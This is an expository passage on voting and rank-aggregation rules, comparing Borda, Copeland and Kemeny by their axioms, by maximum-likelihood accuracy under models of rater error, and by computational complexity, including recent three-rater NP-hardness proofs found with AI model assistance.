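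So reinforcement does not by itself favour either side. Brandl and Peters (2018), in *An axiomatic characterization of the Borda mean rule*, study rules that divide the options into an approved and a disapproved group, rather than picking winners or ranking them. For these rules, neutrality, reinforcement, faithfulness and the condition about options that tie with every other option lead to a rule that approves options with above-average Borda scores and disapproves those with below-average ones. Much the same conditions lead to Kemeny when the output is a ranking.

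Duncan Black proposed a simpler compromise that chooses the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise uses Borda. Young and Levenglick call this "somewhat ad hoc", and it fails reinforcement, as all Condorcet-consistent methods of choosing winners do.

Copeland fails reinforcement for both winners and rankings. In the five-option example with 19 raters, Copeland ranks A first with three narrow wins despite a heavy loss to E. Suppose a second group of 19 has the same rankings with B and E swapped, so that A again has three narrow wins but loses heavily to B. Copeland puts A first in each group, but in the merged group A loses to both B and E by 8, and C comes first with three wins. Reinforcement also fails for complete rankings when the original 11-rater cycle is merged with a cycle in the opposite direction, formed by two raters each for A > C > B, C > B > A and B > A > C. Copeland returns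 a three-way tie for each group but B > C > A for all 17 raters.

### Should balanced cycles cancel out?

Saari has long argued that a rule should ignore cycles, as Borda does, and that the Condorcet winner is a "seriously flawed" standard (Saari 1999). The mathematics writer Dana Mackenzie summarised his argument in a 2000 article, quoted in *Prof. Donald G. Saari and his (sometimes wrong or wrongheaded) statements*. According to this argument, most people agree that a perfectly balanced cycle should be a tie, and many would also agree that two raters with exactly opposite rankings should cancel. The first judgement supports positional rules and the second supports rules based on pairwise comparisons, and Borda is the only rule that is both.

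Suppose that two raters rank A > B > C and three rank B > A > C. B is the Condorcet winner and comes first under all three rules. Now add six more raters, two each with A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. These six rankings give every option the same number of first, second and third places, but adding them makes A the Condorcet winner. Among all 11 raters, A beats B by 6 to 5 and C by 7 to 4, so Copeland and Kemeny switch from B to A. Borda gives each option 6 more points and keeps B ahead of A, by 14 to 13. The six new raters have no collective favourite, so arguably they should not decide the result.

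A supporter of Condorcet can answer that the newcomers are balanced across all three options but not between A and B, since four of the six prefer A. If C withdrew, Borda would also rank A above B, 6 to 5. Borda's order of A and B therefore depends on whether C is on the ballot, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, a condition of Arrow's theorem. Adding near-duplicates of an option can change Borda's result for the same reason. Eric Maskin has defended Borda using a weaker version of the independence condition.

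Kemeny treats A, B and C as tied for first place in a balanced cycle, although it ties only three of the six rankings. This tie alone does not imply that adding a balanced cycle must never change the winner. That conclusion also requires reinforcement for winners, which a supporter of Condorcet already rejects. I think the dispute is mainly about whether to accept reinforcement for winners. The example with the six newcomers makes it attractive, but does not show that anyone who accepts the three-way tie must accept it too.

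Saari's other main objection is that separate pairwise votes lose information, much as departments of an organisation do when they don't talk to each other. His example has 30 voters:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 10 | A > B > C > D > E > F |
| 10 | B > C > D > E > F > A |
| 10 | C > D > E > F > A > B |

Suppose the group first votes between D and E, then matches the winner of each vote against the next candidate, in the order C, B, A, F. F wins the last vote by 20 to 10, even though all 30 voters rank C, D and E above F. Adding up each candidate's votes across all pairwise comparisons gives Borda's result, with C first on 120, B and D on 90, A and E on 60, and F on 30.

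This is a convincing case against a sequence of votes, but a much weaker one against Kemeny, which also uses all the pairwise counts together. Kemeny returns B > C > D > E > F > A and overrules only one majority, the 20 to 10 for A over B. Under Copeland, B and C tie for first with four wins each. Two thirds of the voters prefer B to C, but ten voters rank B last, while nobody ranks C below third. Saari presumes that C is the group's favourite, but a supporter of Kemeny need not agree.

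Risse (2005) replies in this way in *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet*. He distinguishes simple majority rule, which combines the results of pairwise votes and may produce a cycle, from what he calls the Condorcet Proposal, which selects the ranking that the most pairwise votes support. The Proposal always gives the same result as Kemeny. Risse argues that some of Saari's arguments work against simple majority rule but not against the Proposal.

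A single rater who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A produces the same margins as three consistent raters in a balanced cycle, so Kemeny gives the same result in both cases. So does Borda, which depends on the same margins. Nitzan and Rubinstein, in *A further characterization of Borda ranking method*, even derive Borda without assuming that raters are consistent. A defender of Borda could still argue that it turns circular preferences into a tie, so they do no harm.

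Risse thinks Borda and Kemeny both maximise something reasonable. Borda selects the options with the most support across the raters' rankings, and Kemeny selects the ranking with the most support across pairwise votes. He thinks neither Borda's defenders nor Condorcet's have an argument that should convince the other side, so some people will lose under one reasonable rule when they would have won under another. This seems right to me as far as the formal arguments go, since each side's best argument assumes a condition that the other rejects.

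Saari also cites results on paradoxes, saying that with seven candidates, counting first places allows more than 10⁵⁰ times as many as Borda. That is a strong reason to prefer Borda to other positional rules, but the comparison does not include Kemeny or Copeland. He also claims that Borda is the positional rule least open to strategic voting, but this depends on how one measures manipulation. Wilson and Pritchard calculate how often some coalition of voters, of any size, could get a result it prefers by misreporting its rankings. With three options and many voters under IAC, this is possible 50.2 percent of the time for Borda and 29.2 percent for counting first places. Saari's reasoning is about the boundary between honest and manipulated outcomes, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

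In the table below, "yes" means that the property holds for every profile.

| Property | Borda | Copeland | Kemeny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the first choice of more than half the raters first | No | Yes | Yes |
| Puts a Condorcet winner first | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ranks the whole Smith set above the other options | No | Yes | Yes |
| Never puts a Condorcet winner last | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Never puts a Condorcet loser first | Yes | Yes | Yes |
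| Satisfies reinforcement for winners | Yes | No | No |
| Satisfies reinforcement for rankings | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gives the same result after a balanced cycle joins | Yes | No | No |

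## Which rule best recovers the truth when disagreement is error?

Formal arguments do not settle the dispute between Borda's defenders and Condorcet's, but when raters are estimating a fact, we can also compare rules by how often each one gives the right answer. Procaccia, Reddi and Shah (2012), in *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives*, take their example from EteRNA, an online game whose players propose designs for RNA molecules and vote on them. A laboratory can synthesise only a few of the designs, but it then learns whether those fold into a stable shape.

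### Condorcet's model and the Kemeny ranking

Condorcet assumed that there is one true ranking, that each rater orders each pair of options correctly with the same probability, above one half, and that all the judgements are independent. He worked out how best to recover the true ranking for two and three options. In *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, Young (1988) showed that the general solution is Kemeny's rule.

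The derivation is short. Suppose that r is the true ranking. Then every pairwise judgement that agrees with r had probability p, and every judgement that disagrees had probability 1 − p. If the raters made N judgements in total, cost(r) of them disagree with r, so

P(profile, given r) = p^(N − cost(r)) × (1 − p)^cost(r) = p^N × φ^cost(r), where φ = (1 − p)/p

N is the same for every ranking, and φ is below 1 because p is above one half. The probability is therefore highest for the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the votes, which is the Kemeny ranking. Statisticians call it the *maximum likelihood estimate*, the answer that makes the data most probable. You can find it without knowing the value of p.

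In the 11-rater profile from the earlier sections, B > C > A has 12 pairwise disagreements with the raters' rankings and C > A > B has 14. If p is 0.6, each extra disagreement multiplies a ranking's likelihood by 2/3, so the likelihood of B > C > A is 2.25 times that of C > A > B, the next most likely ranking. If all six rankings were equally likely beforehand, the probability that B > C > A is correct, given the raters' rankings, is 52 percent.

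A rater who judges every pair independently may produce a cycle instead of a ranking. With three options and p = 0.6, this happens 24 percent of the time. The *Mallows model*, from 1957, assumes that a rater who produces a cycle starts again. The probability of a ballot is then proportional to φ raised to the power of the ballot's Kendall tau distance from the true ranking. The constant of proportionality does not depend on which ranking is true, so the Kemeny ranking is again the most likely one.

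Both models are crude about how people err. In Condorcet's model, raters confuse the best option with the worst as often as they confuse neighbours, meaning options next to each other in the true ranking. In the Mallows model, with p = 0.6 and three options, raters order neighbours correctly 60 percent of the time and the top and bottom options 66 percent of the time, but the size of the gap in quality still has no effect. The Bradley–Terry model, common in AI training, accounts for that gap by giving each option a score. Models in which p rises with the distance between two options lead to rules other than Kemeny's.

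### The most likely winner

The option most likely to be best is not always at the top of the most likely ranking. To find the probability that an option is best, one has to add up the probabilities of all the rankings that put it first. For the 11 raters, the result depends on p:

| p | A is best | B is best | C is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 6% | 55% | 39% |
| 0.52 | 26% | 36% | 38% |

The two rankings with B on top have 12 and 19 pairwise disagreements with the votes, and the two with C on top have 14 and 15. When p is high, the ranking with 12 disagreements is much more likely than any other, so B is ahead. When p is low, all the rankings are almost equally likely, and C's two fairly good rankings are together more likely than B's good one and bad one. The lead changes at a p of about 0.544.

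C is the Borda winner, as expected when p is close to one half. In that case, φ is 1 − ε for some tiny ε, and φ^cost is roughly 1 − ε × cost, so the option most likely to be best is the one with the lowest average cost across the rankings that put it on top. Among all the rankings with option a on top, any two other options appear in each order equally often, so those pairs add the same amount to the average whichever option is on top. The averages therefore differ only in the number of judgements that put something above a, which is lowest for the option with the highest Borda score. In the example, the average cost is 27.5 minus the Borda score, which gives 14.5 for C, 15.5 for B and 19.5 for A.

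Young made this point against Condorcet, who had argued that a majority winner is the option most likely to be best. The five raters whose majority favourite loses under Borda are a counterexample. Three of them rank A > B > C and two rank B > C > A. If p is 0.55, B has a 44 percent chance of being best and A has a 40 percent chance, although a majority prefers A to each rival. A is more likely to be best only when p exceeds about 0.594. Elkind and Shah write in *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational* that Young's calculation appears to be flawed, because he allowed raters to have cyclic preferences when he meant to study rankings. Procaccia and colleagues supplied a correct proof.

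This argument supports Borda only when p is close to one half, and how close it must be depends on the number of raters. With 100 copies of each of the 11 raters, the switch from C to B occurs at a p of about 0.5004 instead of 0.544, because the larger group provides far more evidence at any given p. The raters' judgements also provide evidence about p. B > C > A agrees with 21 of the 33 judgements, or 64 percent. That somewhat overstates the raters' accuracy, because B > C > A is the ranking that fits their judgements best, but it suggests that p is well above the point where the switch occurs.

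Elkind and Shah propose returning every option that is the most likely winner for some value of p. For the 11 raters, this gives B and C. In their simulations with five or seven options and as many raters, the method returned fewer than 1.3 options on average.

In simulations by Procaccia and colleagues with ten options, ten raters and p = 0.55, Borda was clearly better than Kemeny, Copeland and counting first places at including the best option in a shortlist, and almost as good as the theoretical optimum. At p = 0.6, Borda's lead was smaller because most of the rules did well. The same paper connects Borda to Kemeny. When the task is to name the top t options in the right order and p is close to one half, the best method picks the ordered list with the highest score, which is the sum of its options' Borda scores minus the number of judgements that contradict the list's order. If t is 1,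 this picks the Borda winner. If t covers all the options, every ranking has the same total Borda score, so only the disagreements matter and the method becomes Kemeny's.

### Is every rule right for some kind of error?

In *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2005) asked, for each common voting rule, whether some pattern of error would make it the maximum likelihood estimate, assuming that raters err independently and in the same way.

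For Borda and every other positional rule, there is a pattern of error that makes the rule's answer the most likely truth, both for the best option and for the whole ranking. For the Borda winner, suppose that a ballot becomes twice as probable with each place higher that it puts the best option, and that the order of the others is random. With three options, a rater then puts the best one first with probability 4/7, second with 2/7 and last with 1/7. Multiplying over all raters gives a likelihood proportional to 2 raised to the option's Borda score. C, with 13 points from the 11 raters, is therefore twice as likely to be best as B, with 12. A one-point lead would give the same ratio in a group of any size. These raters can partly recognise the best option but know nothing about the order of the rest, whereas Mallows raters have some idea of the whole order.

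Copeland is not the maximum likelihood rule for any pattern of independent rater errors. If the votes of two independent groups each make the same answer the most likely one, their combined votes do too, because the probabilities multiply. A maximum likelihood rule must therefore satisfy a version of reinforcement. Conitzer and Sandholm show that Copeland fails this condition for both winners and rankings, even without ties.

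Picking the top option in the Kemeny ranking also fails this test, because no Condorcet-consistent method of choosing winners satisfies reinforcement. This is compatible with the Mallows results because Mallows raters are independent given the whole true ranking, but not given only its top option. The rest of the true ranking still influences how all of them rank the options.

This classification depends heavily on the independence assumption. Without it, *any* rule is a maximum likelihood estimate for some pattern of error, because one can assume that the profiles on which the rule would be wrong never occur. Fitting some model of error is therefore little reason to favor a rule unless people plausibly make errors of that kind.

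### How many rankings does each rule need?

A rule that is never the maximum likelihood estimate may still find the truth with a little more data. *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?* (Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah, 2015) calculates how many rankings drawn from the Mallows model a rule needs to recover the entire true ranking with a given reliability. Kemeny, with ties broken at random, needs the fewest of any rule. But the number grows only logarithmically with the number of options for Kemeny, Copeland and every other rule that returns the majority ranking when there is one, and no rule can improve on that rate.

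Majorities quickly become reliable as raters join. Under the Mallows model, the expected margin for the correct order of any pair is at least 2p − 1 per rater, so the chance of a wrong majority shrinks exponentially with the number of raters. With p = 0.6, by a standard bound, about 340 raters are enough to get all 45 majorities among ten options right with 95 percent probability. For 100 options, which have 4,950 pairs, about 575 are enough. Once every majority is right, there are no cycles, and Copeland and Kemeny return the same ranking. Ignoring the size of majorities therefore makes Copeland less accurate mainly in small groups.

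Counting first places does far worse. Raters seldom put a bad option first, so first places contain almost no information about the order at the bottom. With 30 options and p = 0.6, the worst option comes first on about one ballot in 380,000. The number of rankings needed to recover the whole order grows exponentially with the number of options. But Caragiannis and colleagues cite earlier work, in a different model, in which counting first places was not far from optimal for finding a single correct option.

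For Borda, they could prove only that a polynomial number of rankings is enough. Sima, Rana and Milenkovic (2024), in *Federated Aggregation of Mallows Rankings*, improved this to a logarithmic number. They use the fact that the probability of a Mallows rater placing an option d or more places from its true position falls exponentially in d, so average positions settle quickly. The number of rankings needed therefore grows at the same rate for all three rules. However, the theorem is not useful for estimating how many rankings are needed in practice. For ten options, p = 0.6 and 95 percent reliability, its formula gives almost 90 million.

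If the group is large enough, these results hold without the exact Mallows formula, as long as a ballot is less probable the further it is from the truth. Swapping two correctly ordered options on a ballot always moves it further away, so most raters put the better option higher, and both majorities and average positions give the true order. *Modal Ranking*, by Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah, recommends an even more robust rule for very large groups, which is to choose the ranking that the most raters submitted. With ten options there are 3.6 million possible rankings, so most groups are too small for this rule.

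### Raters who copy each other

All these results assume that raters err independently. Procaccia, Shah and Sodomka, in *Ranked Voting on Social Networks*, call this assumption unrealistic when raters influence each other. Suppose the five raters with B > C > A in the 11-rater profile all copied one website. If we count their rankings as one opinion, C beats A by 5 to 2 and beats B by 4 to 3, and A beats B by 6 to 1, so the Kemeny ranking changes from B > C > A to C > A > B.

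*Aggregating Correlated Estimations with (Almost) no Training* derives the same correction for numerical estimates. If all members of a group make identical errors, the maximum likelihood weight of each member is one divided by the size of the group. But it is difficult to know who belongs to which group. Raters may agree because they share a source or because they are all right, and their answers alone may not show which.

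Adding raters does not correct an error they all share. If there is a 10 percent chance that the same misleading clue fools everybody, the group will be wrong at least 10 percent of the time, however large it is. But *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) reviews results showing that majorities can remain reliable when correlations among raters are mostly local, and that accuracy can even improve when raters tend to make different mistakes, which offset each other.

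### Raters with different skills

Unequal skill is easier to handle, at least if the skills are known. If rater i is right with probability p_i, the derivation of Kemeny's rule still works, but each rater's disagreements are weighted by ln(p_i/(1 − p_i)). An expert who is right 90 percent of the time counts as much as 5.4 raters who are right 60 percent of the time. If this expert joins the 11 raters with the ranking A > B > C, the weighted margin of C over A drops from 7 to 1.6, and the weighted Kemeny ranking becomes A > B > C. A rater who is right less than half the time gets a negative weight.

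Weighting raters by skill requires estimating their skills, and a mistake can give a confident but poor rater too much influence. Unweighted rules, which don't need these estimates, are a fallback. *Concentric mixtures of Mallows models for top-k rankings* (2020) studies experts and non-experts whose rankings vary around the same true ranking, and proves that Borda still recovers it with enough rankings.

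Dishonest raters are a harder problem. *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics* (2021) considers a Mallows model in which a small fraction of the ballots is corrupt. If a method uses each rater's ranking of only a few options, its worst-case error grows with the square root of the total number of options. Methods that use complete rankings can avoid this growth.

### When there is no true ranking

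Suppose that 60 people want A > B > C and 40 want C > B > A, and nobody is mistaken. With p = 0.6, and all rankings equally likely beforehand, the Mallows model gives A > B > C a probability above 99.9 percent of being the true ranking. The calculation is correct, but the model assumes a true ranking where none exists and counts the wishes of 40 people as errors.

In this case the problem is visible in the profile. If A > B > C were the truth, about 63 of the 100 raters should have submitted one of the four rankings between the two extremes, and none did. Kemeny's rule cannot be used to detect this because it uses only the margins. Real conflicts rarely split raters this cleanly, and a bad fit could also mean that people err differently than Mallows assumed.

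In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) raise this objection to the usual way of training chatbots on human comparisons, which also relies on maximum likelihood. They argue that people can legitimately disagree about a chatbot's answers because they have different values, and that developers should then choose a rule by the principles it satisfies. Kemeny remains a candidate, but because there is then no truth to recover, its defenders would have to appeal to how it treats majorities and merged groups.

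## How much does each rule cost to compute?

With n raters and m options, Borda takes about nm steps, because a computer reads each ballot once and adds m numbers to the running totals. Copeland takes on the order of nm² steps, because it needs the pairwise counts and each ballot contains m(m − 1)/2 pairs. For 1,000 raters and 100 options, Borda needs 100,000 additions and Copeland about 5 million comparisons, and a laptop can easily do either.

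Kemeny needs the same counts and then a search for the best of m! possible rankings (m factorial, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to m). Once the counts are in a table, searching takes no longer for a million raters than for eleven. What matters is the number of options:

| Options | Possible rankings | Steps with the subset method described below |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 256 |
| 9 | 362,880 | 41,472 |
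| 20 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 419 million |
| 30 | 2.7 × 10³² | 966 billion |
| 100 | 9.3 × 10¹⁵⁷ | 1.3 × 10³⁴ |

Datasets of ranked chatbot answers belong at the top of this table because they have few answers per prompt. A CoVal prompt has four, so finding the Kemeny ranking for all 1,399 prompts by brute force means checking 33,576 rankings. Brute force would still be fast enough with nine answers per prompt. With 20, a computer that checked a billion rankings per second would need about 77 years for a single prompt. Nobody can list every answer a chatbot might write, so training replaces the search with a smooth loss function.

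### What NP-hardness means

The evidence that Kemeny rankings are hard to compute comes from comparing the problem with other problems. The time needed to try every ranking isn't evidence of this, because that method is crude.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" has a proof that is quick to check. One example is whether any ranking of these options has at most 12 disagreements with the raters. If someone finds such a ranking, we can check it by counting its disagreements. "Quick" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as m³, whereas 2^m grows faster than any such power. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found a quick method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, but this is the unsolved P versus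 NP question.

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved in 1989 that computing a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard. The proof, as Peters retells it, starts from any diagram of arrows and gives each arrow a margin of 2. Debord's method then constructs raters with these margins, and their Kemeny ranking identifies the fewest arrows that must be reversed to remove every cycle. A fast algorithm for Kemeny would therefore also quickly solve this problem, called feedback arc set, which is NP-hard.

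### How few raters make the problem hard?

This construction uses two raters for every arrow, so it doesn't show whether a Kemeny ranking is hard to compute when there are only a few raters. With two raters, it is easy. Any pair they disagree about adds 1 to the total disagreement in either order, so every ranking that keeps the order they agree on for all other pairs is a Kemeny ranking, including each rater's own.

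Dwork and colleagues proved in 2001 that finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard even with four raters. Bachmeier and colleagues later explained why by placing a new option in the middle of every arrow. This does not change how many arrows need reversing, and four raters can produce any diagram altered in this way. Adding two raters with opposite rankings changes no margin, so the result extends to every larger even number of raters.

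Odd numbers of raters are harder to analyze because they cannot tie on a pair of options. Their diagram is therefore a tournament, with an arrow between every two options, and until the mid-2000s nobody had shown that the feedback arc set problem is NP-hard for tournaments. In 2019, Bachmeier and colleagues proved that seven raters can produce a version of the hard tournaments that Conitzer had constructed in 2006, which left only the cases of three and five raters open. Dwork and colleagues had asked about three raters in 2001, and Peters proved in July 2026 that three are enough to make the problem NP-hard. Adding two opposite rankings extends the result to five raters.

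### Peters's reduction from MAX CUT

MAX CUT is the problem of dividing the points of a network into a left part and a right part so that as many links as possible run between the two. It is NP-hard. Peters turns any network into three rankings whose Kemeny ranking gives the best division. The basic component is a profile with six options:

| Rater | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | A > E > F > B > C > D |
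| 2 | B > D > F > A > C > E |
| 3 | C > D > E > A > B > F |

Every majority here is 2 to 1. The majorities follow alphabetical order, except that D beats A, E beats B and F beats C. Of the 720 possible rankings, exactly two contradict only three majorities: A > B > C > D > E > F and D > A > E > B > F > C. Both have a Kemeny score of 18, and all the others score higher, so the component can represent a choice between two options.

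Peters gives each point of the network its own switch. Alphabetical order puts the point in the left part, and the other order puts it in the right. He also replaces each of the six options with a block of M options, where M is very large. Overruling a fourth majority inside a switch then adds a penalty of M², which is more than a ranking could save elsewhere.

Each link gets two further options, ℓ and r. Their wins and losses against the switches are arranged so that ℓ has a cheap position only if at least one end of the link is on the left, and r only if at least one end is on the right. If the link runs between the parts, both have cheap positions. Otherwise one of them does not, and the cost rises by M. With every ℓ and r in its best position, the total is

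cost = constant − M × (number of links between the parts) + (a remainder smaller than M)

A ranking with the lowest cost therefore gives a division with the most links between the parts.

The last step is to show that three raters can produce all these majorities. At each switch where the exact position of ℓ or r matters, one rater ranks it above the whole switch and another ranks it below, so their votes cancel and the third rater's placement decides the result.

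An AI model found this reduction. Peters had been asking language models to prove hardness for five raters, with little success. He then gave the task to GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model in a mode that uses many subagents, along with the papers by Conitzer and by Bachmeier and colleagues. He told it not to try to produce Conitzer's tournaments with five raters, because he thought that approach would fail. After working alone for about 6 hours and 45 minutes, it returned a correct but complicated reduction, with 26 options in each switch. Peters used the same model and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to simplify it. Claude made little progress on three raters, but GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra used Claude's notes and scripts, together with the five-rater reduction, to find a reduction for three in roughly four hours.

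Peters says his main mathematical contribution was simplifying the result. For example, he suggested restricting which points may be linked, which allowed a smaller switch. With help from Claude models, he also formalised the reduction's correctness in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

### A second proof, and the problem of finding only the winner

In *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*, Madarasi (2026) independently proved the three-rater result in the same month, also by a reduction from MAX CUT, and extended it in two ways.

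Finding a Kemeny ranking is easy if every majority contains more than two thirds of the raters. There can then be no cycle, because the three majorities in a three-way cycle contain, on average, at most two thirds of the raters, as in the 11-rater profile. Without a cycle, the majority ranking is the only Kemeny ranking. Madarasi shows that two thirds is the exact boundary. With nine raters, for instance, the problem is easy if every majority has at least seven members, but NP-hard if some may have only six.

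Finding only who comes first in a Kemeny ranking is no easier. Hemaspaandra, Spakowski and Vogel proved in 2005 that deciding whether a given option comes first in some Kemeny ranking is complete for a class called Θ₂ᵖ, which computer scientists believe to be larger than NP. A ranking with A on top shows that a certain number of disagreements with the raters is possible, but not that every other ranking has at least as many. One would have to ask, for each possible number, whether any ranking achieves it and whether a ranking with A on top does, and then compare the answers. Θ₂ᵖ consists of the problems that a quick algorithm could solve if it could submit one such list of NP questions and receive all the answers. Madarasi proved that finding the winner is this hard even with three raters, which Peters had only thought likely. Checking whether a proposed ranking is a Kemeny ranking is also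 hard with three raters.

These worst-case results show that no quick method is likely to work on every profile, but hard profiles may be rare in practice.

### Searching sets instead of rankings

Suppose we know which options fill the top places, but not in which order. The best order among them does not depend on how the remaining options are ranked, since every option in the top group is above every option outside it either way. It is therefore enough to store the lowest cost for each set S of options, building up from small sets to large ones:

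best(S) = the minimum, over each option v in S, of best(S without v) + (sum of n(v, u) over the other options u in S)

Here v is the option in last place within S, and n(v, u) counts the raters who wanted it above u. On the 11-rater profile, the best costs for two options are 5 for A and B, 2 for A and C, and 4 for B and C. With all three options, the choices are:

- A last: 4 + 6 + 2 = 12
- B last: 2 + 5 + 7 = 14
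- C last: 5 + 9 + 4 = 18

The minimum is 12, and tracing back the choices that produced it gives the Kemeny ranking, B > C > A. With m options, there are 2^m sets and each takes at most m² steps, so the total is about 2^m m² steps. This method, called dynamic programming, handles 20 options easily. At 30, it has to store results for more than a billion sets, so memory becomes a problem as well as time.

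Karpinski and Schudy (2010), in *Faster Algorithms for Feedback Arc Set Tournament, Kemeny Rank Aggregation and Betweenness*, apply the same idea to far fewer sets. Their algorithm starts from the Borda ranking, calculates how far each option could be from its place in the Kemeny ranking, and skips every set that would put an option outside that range. The running time is 2^O(√D) plus a polynomial in m, where D is the average number of pairs on which a rater disagrees with the Kemeny ranking and O(√D) means at most a constant times √D. The Kemeny ranking is therefore much faster to compute when raters mostly agree, even with many options.

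### What the refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

Karpinski and Schudy also argued that √D in the exponent was essentially the best possible. Their argument assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding values for yes-or-no variables that satisfy a list of conditions with three variables each. The hypothesis is that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables v. OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted it in October 2026. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine et al., 2026) gives the exponent of the new algorithms as a constant times v log log v/√(log v), which grows slightly more slowly than v.

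The argument for the lower bound therefore no longer holds. Karpinski and Schudy had shown that a much faster algorithm for weighted tournaments, the general problem that includes Kemeny, would give a much faster algorithm for Vertex Cover, the problem of finding the fewest points of a network that touch every link. They assumed that no such algorithm for Vertex Cover exists, but the refutation provides one.

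A slightly weaker bound still holds if the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990, is true. It implies that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with an exponent of v^(1−ε) for any fixed ε above zero, and the new algorithms are consistent with it. Brunner and colleagues show that it also rules out an exponent of v^(1−ε) for Vertex Cover, where v is now the number of points. Combined with Karpinski and Schudy's reduction, this rules out an exponent of D^(1/2−ε) for weighted tournaments, so their algorithm would still be close to the best possible.

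The refutation does not make Kemeny rankings faster to compute either. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) explains that a faster 3-SAT algorithm helps with another problem only if the translation into 3-SAT is compact enough. Writing each option's place in binary takes about m log m yes-or-no variables, so the exponent in the new algorithms' running-time bound grows faster than m, which makes the bound worse than the subset method's. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes the same obstacle for problems whose solutions must form a connected network. The algorithms are also unlikely to be practical, according to *Implications of Sub-Exponential Counting for Quantum Advantage* (2026).

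The NP-hardness results are unaffected. They do not rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and the new 3-SAT algorithms still take far longer than polynomial time.

### Exact rankings of hundreds of options

For longer lists, the usual approach is integer programming. Each pair of options x and y gets a variable that is 1 if x ranks above y and 0 if y ranks above x. The program minimises the total disagreement with the raters, subject to conditions that forbid cycles of three options. Forbidding these also rules out longer cycles, so the variables describe a ranking. With 100 options, there are 4,950 pairs and 323,400 of these conditions. Commercial solvers can handle such problems, but *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules for the Kemeny aggregation* (Phung and Hamel, 2025) reports that their running times become very unpredictable from about 100 options.

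Finding a Kemeny ranking takes less computation if we first settle the order of as many pairs as possible. Suppose a majority prefers x to y, but a ranking puts y above x with other options in between. We could move x to just above y, or move y to just below x. Either move gains the margin of x over y but may lose some margins against the options in between. If at least one of the two moves gives a net gain for every possible set of options in between, then every Kemeny ranking puts x above y.

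In the earlier five-option profile with 19 raters, this settles seven of the ten pairs. B beats E by 9. If E stood above B, moving B up to just above E would gain 9 and lose at most 2, since A and D beat B by only 1 each and C loses to B. So B must be above E, and similar sums put C and D above E. E must also be above A, because moving A down to just below E would gain 9 and lose at most 3. B, C and D are therefore all above A, even though a majority prefers A to each of them. Only the order of B, C and D is left to search.

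Phung and Hamel use a stronger version of the test, which weighs the two changes against each other. They repeat it because each settled pair makes others easier to settle. In one experiment, ten simulated raters ranked 500 options, each with a 54 percent chance of ordering two neighbouring options correctly. The method settled more than 99 percent of the pairs in less than half a second. The largest group that still had to be solved as a unit averaged 39 options, compared with 206 when the options were divided by majorities alone. When raters were right only 51 percent of the time, the method still settled about 95 percent of the pairs, but the largest group contained almost all 500 options.

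They also tested more than 5,300 collections of real rankings on a laptop, and all but four finished within the 300-second limit. The longest lists had between 321 and 1,080 options, and those that finished took less than four seconds on average. Real raters therefore seem to agree enough that most collections are far from the worst case.

### Rankings that are nearly as good

When finding an exact Kemeny ranking takes too long, a ranking with almost as few pairwise disagreements with the input rankings may be enough. A method has an approximation factor of 2 if its ranking never has more than twice the minimum number of disagreements.

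The simplest way to approximate the Kemeny ranking is to pick one rater at random and use that rater's ranking. Its expected total distance from all the raters' rankings is at most 2K, where K is the Kemeny ranking's total distance. This is because the distance between two raters' rankings is at most the sum of their distances from the Kemeny ranking. Adding this up over all the raters and averaging over the random choice gives K + K = 2K. In the six-option switch above, each rater's own ranking has a total distance of 20, slightly more than the minimum of 18.

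| Method | Cost compared with the minimum |
|---|---|
| A random rater's ranking | At most 2 times, on average |
| The ranking with the smallest total shift in places (the footrule method) | At most 2 times |
| Copeland | At most 4 times |
| Borda | At most 5 times |
| Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy's scheme | At most 1 + ε times, for any chosen ε above 0 |

Phung and Hamel report the factors for Borda, Copeland and the footrule method in their 2026 paper on approximations. The footrule method adds up how many places each option moves between two rankings. This sum is always between one and two times the Kendall tau distance, which is why the method's factor is 2. Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy's 2007 scheme can get as close to the minimum as desired in polynomial time, but getting closer takes longer.

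These factors are worst-case guarantees, so a method with a lower factor is not necessarily better in most cases. If each rater orders each pair correctly 60 percent of the time, as in Condorcet's model, the true ranking disagrees with a given rater on 40 percent of pairs, while two raters disagree with each other on 48 percent. A randomly chosen rater's ranking therefore has about 20 percent more disagreements with the other raters than the true ranking does, however many raters there are. Borda and Copeland have worse guarantees, but they find the true ranking once there are enough raters.

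We can also bound a ranking's error on a particular profile without knowing the minimum. For each pair of options, any ranking must disagree with at least as many raters as are in the minority, so the sum of these minorities is a lower bound on its total disagreements. In the example with 11 raters, that sum is also 11. The Borda ranking has 15 disagreements, so it can be at most 4 above the minimum, and it is actually 3 above. Phung and Hamel derive a tighter bound from pairs whose order they have already settled.

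Their paper also describes a method that combines settled pairs with approximation. The method divides the options into ordered blocks, solves the small blocks exactly and orders the large ones at random. The tests used 50 options and raters who were right about neighbouring options 53 percent of the time. One version, which solved blocks of up to 16 options exactly, found a Kemeny ranking for all 100 profiles with 20 raters. With five raters, it found one for only 26 of 100 profiles, but its rankings averaged just 1.5 percent more pairwise disagreements with the raters than the minimum.

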